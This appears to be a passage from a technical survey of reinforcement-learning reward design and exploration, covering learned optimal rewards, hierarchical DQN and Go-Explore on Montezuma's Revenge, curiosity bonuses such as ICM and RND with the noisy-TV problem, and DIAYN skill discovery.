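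These comparisons favour the learned reward, because it had been trained on many earlier lifetimes and the alternatives had not. RL² is a fairer comparison, because it also trains across many lifetimes, but it carries over a policy with memory instead of a reward. RL² did better than the learned reward in the original setting, since its agents already knew how to act. But when Zheng and colleagues reversed the effects of the movement actions in Random ABC, RL² did poorly and the learned reward still worked. The learned reward also worked for agents with added diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning, although the reward network had been trained with a different learning algorithm. The reward depends on where the agent ends up, so it remains useful when the agent's actions or learning algorithm change.

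### Fitness as a formula

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) specify an "evolutionary aligned" reward directly instead of searching for a reward function. Each agent has a string of artificial genes. Its reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes the two agents share. In biology, inclusive fitness similarly counts the success of an animal's relatives.

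They tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent can give up a payoff of c to give another agent b. If the two share a fraction h of their genes, cooperation is worthwhile when hb > c, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. For example, if they share three quarters of their genes and c is 1, b must be more than about 1.33. Among 64 agents that could recognise one another, cooperation appeared where the rule predicts. Without the added payoffs, all the agents defected.

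This reward is based directly on fitness, and other rewards outperformed this kind in the earlier experiments. It could work here because every decision was rewarded immediately, so agents didn't have to discover a long chain of steps. Rosseau and colleagues propose richer worlds with limited resources and changing populations, where rewarding fitness directly might guide learning poorly.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) question whether evolution maximises anything. They argue that organisms need only survive long enough to reproduce, and that no single scale ranks grass against grasshoppers. Bodily needs such as temperature also work more like limits to stay within than quantities to maximise. If they are right, the single fitness score F is a useful simplification for engineers but a poor description of evolution.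 Their argument is conceptual, and they report no simulations of their own.

### Cost, candidates and changed environments

The exhaustive search takes a lot of computation even in a tiny world. For the boxes, testing 54,000 candidates in 200 environments for 10,000 steps each takes 108 billion steps, not counting trials of different learning settings. Gradient methods avoid testing every candidate, but they still need many simulated lifetimes to find a reward that works across environments. Zheng and colleagues couldn't trace the effect of a reward through thousands of policy updates, so they cut the calculation short and used a second network to estimate the remaining return.

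The result also depends on the candidate rewards the designers supply. The search could discover the value of drinking only because they had let the reward depend on thirst. In the gradient experiments of Sorg and colleagues, agents that planned fewer than three steps ahead fell short of the best performance when their rewards were based on recency. When the reward had a separate value for every combination of observation and action, agents reached the best performance at every planning depth, even with a wrong model of the corridors, although learning with that model took more than ten times as long. But a reward this detailed can specify any behaviour, so it is effectively another way to store a policy, and it would be impractical in a large world.

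An optimal reward can also become harmful if the environment changes. If agents in the hungry-thirsty world no longer needed water to eat, the thirst penalty would still send them to drink. Real animals show a similar mismatch, working hard for electrical brain stimulation even when they lack nothing. The reward learned in Non-stationary ABC prepares agents for swaps at regular intervals, but would probably not prepare them for a swap at an unexpected time.

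An optimised reward can still work well when the environment changes slightly. Sorg and colleagues tested the reward optimised for the dark room in a world where a fan blew the agent away from the worm. The agent ate 78 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 81 under the reward optimised for that world and 34 under the designer's reward. Both worlds had an area that the agent modelled badly and did better to avoid, so the same penalty worked in both.

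A change in the agent could matter as much as a change in its surroundings. A reward that compensates for poor planning may distract the agent once it plans well. The experiments on planning depth did not test this, because the researchers optimised a new reward for each depth rather than giving a strong planner a reward tuned for a weak one.

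## Hierarchical DQN and object subgoals on Montezuma's Revenge

Each agent in the optimal-reward experiments kept one reward function for life, but a hierarchical agent can switch between several within one game, earning reward first for reaching a ladder, then a key, then a door. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They compare their method to the search for an optimal reward function, except that the reward changes with the agent's goal.

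### The first room

The player guides an explorer through a pyramid of 24 rooms. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the explorer must do in the first room before scoring: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, run left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to a key. The key is worth 100 points. The explorer must then go back to the top of the room and open one of two doors for another 300. Falling from a platform or touching the enemy, a moving skull, kills the explorer.

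DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. It outscored people on many Atari games but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames. Gorila, a version of DQN that runs on many machines in parallel, averaged 4.16 points, equivalent to collecting one key in every 24 games.

### How h-DQN works

The hierarchical version, h-DQN, has two networks. The meta-controller receives the screen and picks a goal, which is an object such as a ladder, the key or a door. The controller receives the screen and an extra image that marks the goal's location, and it chooses joystick actions until the explorer reaches the goal or dies. A separate piece of code, the internal critic, detects when the explorer reaches the object and gives the controller an intrinsic reward. Then the meta-controller picks another goal.

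The game's score trains only the meta-controller, and the intrinsic reward trains only the controller. Their Q-functions are

controller: Q₁(s,a;g) = E[ r + γ max Q₁(s′,a′;g) ]

meta-controller: Q₂(s,g) = E[ F + γ max Q₂(s″,g′) ]

In the first formula, r is the intrinsic reward for one step towards goal g, and s′ is the next state. In the second, F is the total score gained while g was the goal, s″ is the state in which the controller stopped, and g′ is the next goal.

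At every step, the controller stores the state, goal, action, intrinsic reward and next state. For each goal, the meta-controller stores the state in which it picked the goal, the goal itself, the score F and the state when that goal ended. The records are kept in separate memories, which hold up to a million controller steps and 50,000 goal choices, and each network trains on random samples from its own memory.

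The meta-controller discounts distant rewards less because it works on a slower time scale. With γ = 0.99, an ordinary agent values a reward 200 steps away at about 13 per cent of its full value. The meta-controller discounts once per goal, so if the door is the fourth goal in a sequence, it values the door's 300 points at 97 per cent of their full value at the start.

Training has two phases. For about 2.3 million steps, the meta-controller picks goals at random while the controller learns to reach them. The score has no effect on the controller during this phase, which amounts to pretraining. Both networks then train together for another 2 million steps. Each goal has its own rate of random actions, which falls as the controller gets better at reaching that goal.

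### A chain of six states

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the idea without neural networks, on a row of six states. The agent starts in state 2, and the episode ends when it enters state 1. It earns a reward of 1 if it visited state 6 first and 0.01 otherwise. Moving left always works, but moving right succeeds only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left.

An agent that always tries to go right is therefore equally likely to move either way. It starts one step from state 1, and the two ends are five steps apart, so it reaches state 6 first with probability 1/5. Its average reward is 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 0.01, or about 0.21, the highest possible average.

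| Behaviour | Chance of reaching state 6 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0.01 |
| Left or right by coin flip | 1 in 121 | 0.018 |
| Always right until state 6, then left | 1 in 5 | 0.208 |

Q-learning learned to take the nearby reward of 0.01, as in RiverSwim. The current state also doesn't include whether the agent has visited state 6, so moving left from state 2 usually earned 0.01 but sometimes earned 1.

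For h-DQN, every state was a possible goal. The controller received intrinsic reward for reaching the current goal, so it practised moving right even when this earned no extra reward from the task. The meta-controller learned to pick states 4, 5 and 6, and the average reward rose to about 0.13, which corresponds to reaching state 6 in roughly 12 per cent of episodes, against a maximum of 20 per cent. Part of the gap comes from continued exploration, since random actions on one move in ten would alone lower the maximum average reward to about 0.17.

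### Four hundred points

By the end of the second phase, h-DQN scored about 400 points per episode on Montezuma's Revenge, which is the combined value of the key and one door. The controller first mastered easy goals such as the middle ladder, and later the key and the ladders at the bottom of the room. The meta-controller also came to choose these harder goals more often. The bottom ladders earn no points, so the agent had learned to value them as a way to reach goals that do. The key also helps the agent reach later rewards, but it earns 100 points itself.

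This was a large advance on 4.16, but the designers had given h-DQN a great deal of help. They built a custom object detector for the game, so the agent did not have to discover that ladders and keys are worth reaching. They also wrote the test for success, which was whether the explorer had reached the chosen object. All the goals were in one room, and the experiment did not test whether the controller could use a ladder in another. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that the whole game would still require automatic discovery of objects, a short-term memory and the ability to interrupt a goal before reaching it.

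In *Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Le, Ngo and colleagues (2018) added memory to both of h-DQN's networks. Their agents outperformed h-DQN in gridworlds where they could see only nearby cells, but like h-DQN, they used a predefined list of goals.

### Other sources of subgoals

Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find the subgoals automatically. Their program searches the agent's recent experience for anomalies, such as an unusually large reward or a sudden change of screen, and for the centres of clusters of similar experiences, which it finds with the K-means algorithm. In the first room it identified the key, the doors, ladders, platforms and the rope. Eleven subgoals remained after overlaps were removed, and the agent learned to collect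 400 points after about 2 million steps of joint training.

The discovery still depended on a hand-designed edge detector. During the first 2.5 million steps, the controller practised reaching locations that the detector had picked out, on the assumption that edges indicate objects. This practice helped to produce the experience from which the method identified rewarding places, since the program could recognise the key as an anomaly only after the explorer had reached it and scored. However, an edge detector uses less knowledge of the game than an object detector, and the final score was the same.

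Xing (2019), in *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replaced objects with goals that can be used in many games. The upper level chooses which of 36 blocks of the screen the lower level should change, which direction it should move in and which feature of its own visual network it should alter. The lower level earns intrinsic reward for any of these, plus a share of the game's score. This agent matched the best score of earlier hierarchical agents on Montezuma's Revenge with less training. Versions with only one or two kinds of goal eventually reached the same score, so the extra goals sped up learning but did not raise the final score. On Alien and Frostbite, where rewards are more frequent, all the hierarchical agents did far worse than Ape-X, a strong agent without a hierarchy.

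In *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) used more human help. An expert named four subgoals in order: the bottom of the right-hand stairs, the key, the stairs again and the door. The program counted a subgoal as reached when at least 30 per cent of the pixels in a small box around it changed. The upper level learned from the expert's choices, and Q-learning trained a separate network for each subgoal. Out of 100 runs of up to 4 million frames, 89 learned to get the key and 81 also learned to return to the stairs. Almost half failed to learn the last stretch to the door in that time.

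The team also ran h-DQN with only the first two of these subgoals, and it did not master getting the key in any run. They attribute this to the meta-controller often choosing a bad subgoal, which filled the controller's memory with useless experience. The setup differed from the 2016 experiment in that each subgoal had its own network and there were fewer landmarks along the route. Still, the result suggests that good subgoals and intrinsic rewards are not enough if the agent pursues the subgoals in the wrong order.

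Choosing the order of subgoals is itself an exploration problem, much like deep sea. In a maze of 16 rooms, where the agent had to make 10 to 12 choices among four or five subgoals, h-DQN earned no reward. When the researchers started the agent halfway along the best route, its success rate levelled off at 30 per cent.

### How Go-Explore beat the game

By early 2019, the best agents with intrinsic rewards for novelty or surprise, including random network distillation, averaged up to about 11,500 points. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggests two reasons why such agents get stuck.

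The first is detachment. An agent at a fork may explore part of the left branch, switch to the right one by chance and use up the novelty there. The path back to the unexplored part of the left branch is no longer novel either, so the agent has no incentive to return, and it may have forgotten the way. The second is derailment. An agent must return to a distant place before it can explore beyond it, but its random exploratory actions keep disrupting the journey. If 5 per cent of actions are random, the chance of completing 200 steps without one is about 1 in 28,500. Some random actions are harmless, but many are fatal on a narrow platform.

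Go-Explore keeps an archive of places and explores only after returning to one. In the version without knowledge of the game, it shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 grey image with eight shades. Screens that look the same at this size count as one cell. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those with few visits.
2. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the game, which takes no actions.
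3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive with the actions that led to them, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new one is better.

The resulting list of actions works only if the game behaves identically every time. A second stage therefore uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a neural network. The network has to cope with random disturbances, and it plays from the screen without restoring saved states.

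This version averaged 43,763 points. Another version used hand-written code to extract the explorer's position, room, level and keys from the screen, and defined cells by these features. It averaged 666,474 points, and its best run passed 18 million. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) raised that average to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

| Player | Points | Main help from the designers |
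|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | None specific to the game |
| Gorila DQN | 4.16 | None specific to the game |
| h-DQN | about 400 | Object detector |
| Average human | 4,753 | |
| Best intrinsic-reward agents before Go-Explore | about 11,500 | Varied |
| Go-Explore with shrunken screens (2020) | 43,791 | Saved game states |
| Go-Explore with a learned return policy (2020) | 97,728 | Position, room, level and keys |
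| Human record | 1.2 million | |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game (2020) | 1,731,645 | Saved game states, position, room, level and keys |

Test conditions differed between rows. The last result was limited mainly by the software's cap of 400,000 frames per game. Without the cap, one trained agent often passed 40 million points in the equivalent of 58 hours of play. Once an agent can play almost indefinitely, a new record depends mostly on how long the game lasts and is weak evidence of better exploration. Scores achieved without saved states or hand-coded cells are better evidence of how well an agent explores unaided.

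### What the subgoals added

The object detector in h-DQN supplied a short list of places but not the joystick actions needed to reach them, and the controller could not learn those actions from the score. The intrinsic reward let it learn them by trial and error. This reward also helped in the six-state chain, even though the designers had not singled out any state there. But Kulkarni and colleagues did not test h-DQN with goals at random positions on the screen, so it is unclear how much of the 400 points came from practice at reaching goals in general and how much from a list that already contained the steps of the solution. The result with edges suggests that the list did not have to consist of recognised objects.

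Two of the 2020 Go-Explore experiments separate these contributions better. In one, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned extrinsic reward only for success. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves. An agent with a novelty bonus based on the same hand-designed cells found none in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. This agent earned intrinsic reward for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. The hand-designed cells were therefore not enough without a way to return to earlier progress and build on it.

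The other experiment used the version of Go-Explore that returns to a chosen cell with a learned goal-conditioned policy instead of restoring a saved state. The policy follows the best known route to the cell, using the cells along it as subgoals. After each return, the algorithm chose with equal probability between exploring with random actions and giving the policy further cells to reach. Both methods used the same cells and started from similar situations, but the policy discovered more than four times as many new cells as random actions did. Its advantage grew during training, as skills it had learned on the way to some cells helped it reach others.

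## Rewarding prediction error, and the noisy-TV problem

Before Go-Explore, the strongest agents that used intrinsic reward to explore Montezuma's Revenge were trained to maximize the game's score plus a bonus for novelty or surprise. The simplest such bonus is the error of a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, so the bonus is large in unfamiliar places and small in familiar ones.

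*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) explains why the pixels of a camera image are a bad prediction target, using the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching the leaves, even though they have no effect on anything it does.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

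Pathak and colleagues sort the contents of an image into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it, such as another driver's car, and things that do neither, such as leaves. They want the reward to ignore the leaves. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains a network φ that turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, called features, together with two models:

inverse model: â = g(φ(s), φ(s′))

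forward model: φ̂(s′) = f(φ(s), a)

The inverse model guesses which action the agent took between two images, and its mistakes train φ. Leaves don't help it guess whether the agent turned left, so φ has no reason to record them. The forward model predicts the next features, and its error is the intrinsic reward:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here η sets the scale, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences. However, φ may also leave out important things the agent can't immediately affect, such as a car approaching from a side street.

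The researchers tested ICM in a nine-room maze built in the game Doom, where the only extrinsic reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, an ordinary actor-critic never found it, while agents with ICM or pixel-error bonuses learned to. From 350 steps away, only the ICM agent learned to find it, in about two thirds of the runs. The researchers then replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise and started the agent 270 steps away again. ICM still achieved a perfect score, but the pixel-based agent did much worse. Each comparison used only three runs per method.

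Some of what the agents learned was reusable. An agent that had first explored a different maze on curiosity alone learned to find the vest faster than one that started from scratch with both rewards. In Super Mario Bros., the team trained an agent without extrinsic reward on Level 1 and measured how far it got on later levels:

| Training before the test | Distance on Level 2 | Distance on Level 3 |
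|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then the test level | 466 | 98 |
| Test level only, longest training | 456 | 42 |

Level 2 looks different from Level 1, and the agent needed more training to adapt. On Level 3, more training made the agent worse. It couldn't get past a difficult spot, and nothing before that spot was novel anymore, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly degraded. An agent can therefore lose a skill it learned from curiosity if it keeps training on the curiosity reward alone after the novelty runs out.

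### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the prediction of the future altogether. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks that both read the same image. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor f̂ trains on the images the agent sees to reproduce the target's output, and the intrinsic reward is its error:

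r = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The target's output is an arbitrary label for each image, and the predictor learns the labels of images like those it has trained on. In a test with handwritten digits, predictors were trained mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit a predictor had trained on, the lower its error on new images of it. Ordinary training did not lead the predictor to copy the target exactly, though in principle it could, and it would then make no errors even on images it had never seen.

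The agent also estimates future extrinsic and intrinsic reward separately and adds the two estimates together. The extrinsic estimate counts reward only up to "game over", but the intrinsic one continues into the next game. If it ended there too, an agent attempting a dangerous jump towards an unseen room would risk losing all its future intrinsic reward, and might learn not to try.

Burda and colleagues trained agents for about two billion frames per run. They compared RND with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a bonus, and with a bonus for forward-model error. The average scores were:

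| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 3,426 |
| Forward-model error | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 3,371 |
| RND | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | 3,906 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 3,351 |

To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first method to beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In a longer run, the agent visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, scoring 17,500 points.

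The agent rarely completed the level because doing so requires saving keys. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room is behind two of the doors. The agent must therefore leave easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. Saving keys is an instrumental subgoal, and the novelty bonus gave too little incentive for it. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time.

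### A coin that stays interesting

An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep guessing coin flips. If its model predicts a number between 0 for tails and 1 for heads, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. If the error in a new room starts at 1 and halves with each visit, the total reward from that room never exceeds 2. Eight coin flips also give a reward of 2, and every further flip adds 0.25.

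This is the noisy-TV problem, named after a television showing static. It also affects a related bonus, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome. With a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, which is 1 bit per flip for a fair coin, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the noisy-TV problem in a nine-room maze. The agent started in the first room and received an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the last. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached it, but those also given a forward-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television to the maze, and an action that changed its channel at random, drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after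 long training.

The television slowed both agents that used ICM's features and agents that used features from a fixed random network. ICM had worked despite white noise in the Doom maze because the agent's actions did not affect that noise. The television's picture, however, changes when the agent presses the button. The picture therefore helps the inverse model infer the action, so training encourages φ to encode the picture.

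The problem also arises without a television. In the RND experiments, the Atari games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. The agent with the forward-error bonus learned to go back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, because its model couldn't predict whether the next step would take it across the boundary, and it averaged only 400 points. RND avoids this trap because its target always gives the same output for the same image, so both rooms soon become familiar. A screen that kept producing new kinds of picture could presumably still attract an RND agent.

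### Randomness and ignorance

Researchers call uncertainty that more experience could remove epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world aleatoric. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard breakdown of a model's average squared error:

total error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter of outcomes around their true average. Bias is how far the model's average prediction, across the different sets of experience it could have been trained on, is from that true average. Variance is how much its predictions would differ between those sets.

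If a coin is loaded to land heads nine times in ten, a model that still predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, the same as for a fair coin. But only 0.09 of the loaded coin's error is noise, and the model can remove the other 0.16 by learning. The agent can't tell from the size of the error alone which coin is worth studying.

Prediction error can also stay high for a predictable process if the network is too small to represent it or the agent can't see the relevant part. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* notes that these failures trap an agent in the same way as true randomness.

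### Four remedies and their limits

Oudeyer's robot was rewarded for learning progress, meaning a fall in its prediction error. With this reward, an agent gets nothing for watching the fair coin, and is rewarded for watching the loaded one only while its error falls from 0.25 to 0.09. But learning progress is hard to use with images and large networks, because the agent must decide which past experiences count as the same activity and compare two noisy error estimates. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress was known. Burda and colleagues chose a prediction problem without randomness because they considered such measures computationally demanding and difficult to scale.

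**Disagreement.** Another approach trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. All the models eventually predict 0.5 for the fair coin, so the reward disappears even though each model's error remains. Pathak and others proposed this in 2019 and introduced a test with pairs of handwritten digits, some of which no model can predict. A good reward should end up equally small for both kinds of pair. The method requires training and running several models. The models can also make the same wrong prediction, in which case the agent gets no reward for investigating.

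**Reachability.** In 2018, Nikolay Savinov and colleagues proposed a bonus based on the number of steps between observations. A network learns from the agent's movements to predict whether two observations are within a few steps of each other. The agent stores observations from the current episode and earns a bonus only for reaching a new one that is far from all of them. Changing the channel takes one step, so even an unfamiliar picture should earn no bonus, while reaching a room at the end of a long corridor earns one. But the network must estimate distances correctly for pictures it has never seen. The agent also clears its stored observations between episodes, so it can earn the bonus for the same rooms again.

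**Estimating the noise.** Mavor-Parker and colleagues train one network to predict both the next observation and how far the outcome will scatter around that prediction. The agent's reward is the average, over all parts of the observation, of

(s′ − ŝ′)² − η σ̂²

where ŝ′ is the prediction, σ̂² is the predicted scatter and η is a weight. With η = 1, the fair coin earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

In their version of the digit test, a 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A bonus for plain prediction error stayed much larger for the random pairs, but the new bonus became equal for both kinds of pair. They also tested agents in gridworlds with four and six rooms. Without a television, the two bonuses led to similar amounts of exploration. With a television that the agent could control, only agents with the new bonus explored much of the grid.

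The network's noise estimate can include error that more training would remove. While the network still predicts 0.5 for the loaded coin, the scatter estimate that best fits the data is 0.25, so the reward is zero even though there is something to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues left out a standard penalty on the network's weights partly for this reason. They describe directly estimating epistemic uncertainty from complex observations as an unsolved problem.

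Recent work still treats the problem as open. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) argues that most forward models in this line of work predict a single outcome, which limits their use in random environments. It also points out that the RND bonus is not a count of visits, and that the rate at which it falls with repeated visits depends on the details of training. Belikov suggests making energy scarce in the environment, instead of changing the reward formula, so that an agent can't stay at a source of easy intrinsic reward forever. He outlines an experiment to test this but reports no results. An agent that has to find energy is also no longer learning from curiosity alone.

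### Do the bonuses help beyond one game?

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration, but the published agents differed in much more than their bonuses. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added different bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow (an improved version of DQN), and trained it for 200 million frames per game. The baseline had no bonus and explored only by occasionally taking a random action.

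Besides ICM and RND, they tested two versions of an older bonus, the pseudo-count. An agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so this method estimates a number of visits from a model of how common each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before training on it once more and ρ′ afterwards, the count and the bonus are

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ), r = 1/√N

A familiar screen hardly changes the model, so ρ′ is close to ρ, the count is high and the bonus is small.

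On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the baseline, while ICM scored only slightly above the baseline. RND had no advantage over the older pseudo-counts. On six other games with sparse rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference, and on Gravitar the baseline did significantly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt by about as much on others.

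Taïga and colleagues checked two possible explanations. They tuned two of the bonuses on a different set of games, in case tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made the agents explore too much, but the overall result was the same. They also extended training to a billion frames. The longer training generally didn't help any of the methods on the hard games, and on Montezuma's Revenge it helped only RND.

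This is strong evidence against judging exploration methods by one game, but it doesn't show that bonuses are useless. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), reports that its RND agent used only the bonus formula and left out other techniques important to the original result. The effect of a bonus also depends on the learning agent. Rainbow stores its experience and replays surprising moments more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus that leads it back to the same place. PPO has no such store, which may be why RND helped it so much on Venture and Private Eye.

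### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers often train language models on problems with checkable answers, with an extrinsic reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model can settle early on one way of answering and stop trying others. In 2025, Runpeng Dai and colleagues added two curiosity bonuses to such training. One rewards the model for responses to which it assigned low probability. The other uses disagreement between several estimates of how much reward a response will earn, similar to the ensembles above. They reported modest gains on competition mathematics problems over the same training without the bonuses.

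The bonus for improbable responses has the noisy-TV problem, since a string of random words is also improbable. The reward for correct answers has to outweigh the bonus. Competition mathematics is also a narrow test, and gains there may transfer to other tasks no better than gains on Montezuma's Revenge did.

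## DIAYN and mutual-information skill discovery

A curiosity bonus trains a single policy, and the agent can lose a behaviour once that behaviour stops leading anywhere new, as the Mario agent did on Level 3. Skill-discovery methods train many behaviours together and give each its own code, so the agent can repeat any of them later. The methods in this section reward a behaviour if an observer could tell from its results which code was active.

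### Variational Intrinsic Control

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) introduced an early method of this kind, known as VIC. The agent picks an option, follows it until it ends, and earns reward if its option can be identified from the final state. If two options end in the same place, the agent can earn more by learning to end one of them somewhere else.

The reward is based on the mutual information between the option Z and the final state S, I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S). The difficulty is H(Z|S), which depends on p(z|s), the true probability that option z was running if the agent ended in s. Calculating it requires knowing how often every option leads to every state. VIC instead trains a discriminator, q(z|s), to estimate it. However good or bad the discriminator is,

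I(S;Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)]

where E is the average over options and the states they reach. The two sides differ by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(z|s) and q(z|s). This measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative and is zero only when they match. The right-hand side is known as a variational lower bound.

Information is measured here in nats, using natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If four skills each end in a different room, the mutual information is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If the discriminator assigns only 70 per cent probability to the correct skill in each room, the bound is 1.03 nats. Training the discriminator closes this gap without changing the agent's behaviour. Once the discriminator is accurate, the bound can rise only if the skills become easier to tell apart.

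For a single run, the reward is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z), called the prior, is the probability of choosing z. The average of this reward over many runs equals the bound.

Gregor and colleagues gave an agent 30 options in a grid where each step had a 20 per cent chance of pushing it in a random direction. The agent learned to use each option to reach a different small area. They also tested a second version, which treats the agent's individual actions as the choices to infer. In a noisy 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, agents that could react to the pushes learned to reach about 46 different places reliably, compared with about five for agents that committed to their actions in advance. With the second version, an agent that had practised before a reward appeared in the grid learned to collect it significantly faster, an early sign that the learned behaviour could be reused.

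The original version failed to train when neural networks replaced simple linear functions, unless the reward stayed fixed while the policy learned and vice versa. It also discouraged exploration, because the discriminator has not been trained on new states and often predicts the wrong option there. With 30 equally likely options, a discriminator that gives the right one a probability of 0.01 produces a reward of −1.2, so the agent learns to avoid such states.

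### The DIAYN objective

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, developed the best-known method of this kind, DIAYN. They wanted each skill to determine which states the agent visits. They also wanted an observer to recognise skills from states and not from actions, because some actions have no visible effect, such as gripping a cup more tightly. Finally, they wanted each skill to act as randomly as it could while remaining recognisable. With A for the action, the objective is

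F = I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S)

Expanding the two mutual-information terms gives

F = (H[Z] − H[Z|S]) + H[A|S] − (H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z])

F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]

Sampling skills uniformly maximises H[Z]. The new term, H[A|S,Z], is high when a skill acts unpredictably in a given state. A skill can be both random and recognisable only if it stays far from the states other skills visit, since otherwise a stray action would take it into them.

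The discriminator gives a lower bound in the same way as before:

F ≥ H[A|S,Z] + E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, already favours random actions, which takes care of H[A|S,Z]. Eysenbach and colleagues gave that term a weight of 0.1. The rest becomes the intrinsic reward, r = log q(z|s) − log p(z). With four skills, p(z) is 0.25 and −log p(z) is 1.39, so the rewards are:

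| Probability the discriminator gives to the right skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1.03 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 |

Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a skill z at random at the start of an episode.
2. Run the policy with z for the whole episode, which lasts at most 1,000 steps.
3. Give each state the agent visits to the discriminator and compute the reward.
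4. Update the policy to earn more of this reward.
5. Train the discriminator to name z from the states visited.

At first the skills differ only by accident, and one might lean slightly to the left. Once the discriminator detects this, leaning left earns that skill more reward, and the difference grows. The policy and the discriminator both improve when the skills are easier to tell apart, so training avoids much of the instability of methods in which two networks compete. The reward is rarely negative once the discriminator beats chance, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid ending the episode early.

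### Dividing up a grid

Eysenbach and colleagues worked out what the objective favours for two skills in an N × N grid. If one skill covers the top half evenly and the other covers the bottom half evenly, every cell identifies the skill, so H[Z|S] is 0. H[Z] is log 2, its maximum for two skills, so no pair of skills can score higher when the term for random actions is left out.

"Diversity Is All You Need" describes this even split as the only optimum, but its proof shows only that the split is one of the best solutions. Two skills that each stayed in a different corner would also never overlap, so they would score the same log 2. This is why such methods can produce static skills.

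The term for random actions is larger when skills wander. Each skill can move freely inside its half and has to avoid only steps across the border. Avoiding them lowers the term by at most log 4/(2N), which is 0.17 for a four-row grid and 0.007 for a hundred-row one. Since the reduction comes only from border cells, the objective is higher when the border is short. In a house with two rooms, the shortest border is the doorway.

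Skills can overlap at first and diverge later. In a test where the agent started in a narrow hallway, all the skills went down the hallway together and spread out in the room at the end. The agent earned little reward in the hallway, but the reward it earned later made up for this.

### Changes to VIC, and the Matthew effect

DIAYN differs from VIC in three ways:

| | VIC | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|
| States the discriminator sees | Final state | Every state |
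| Prior over skills | Learned, or fixed | Always equal |
| Bonus for random actions | No | Yes |

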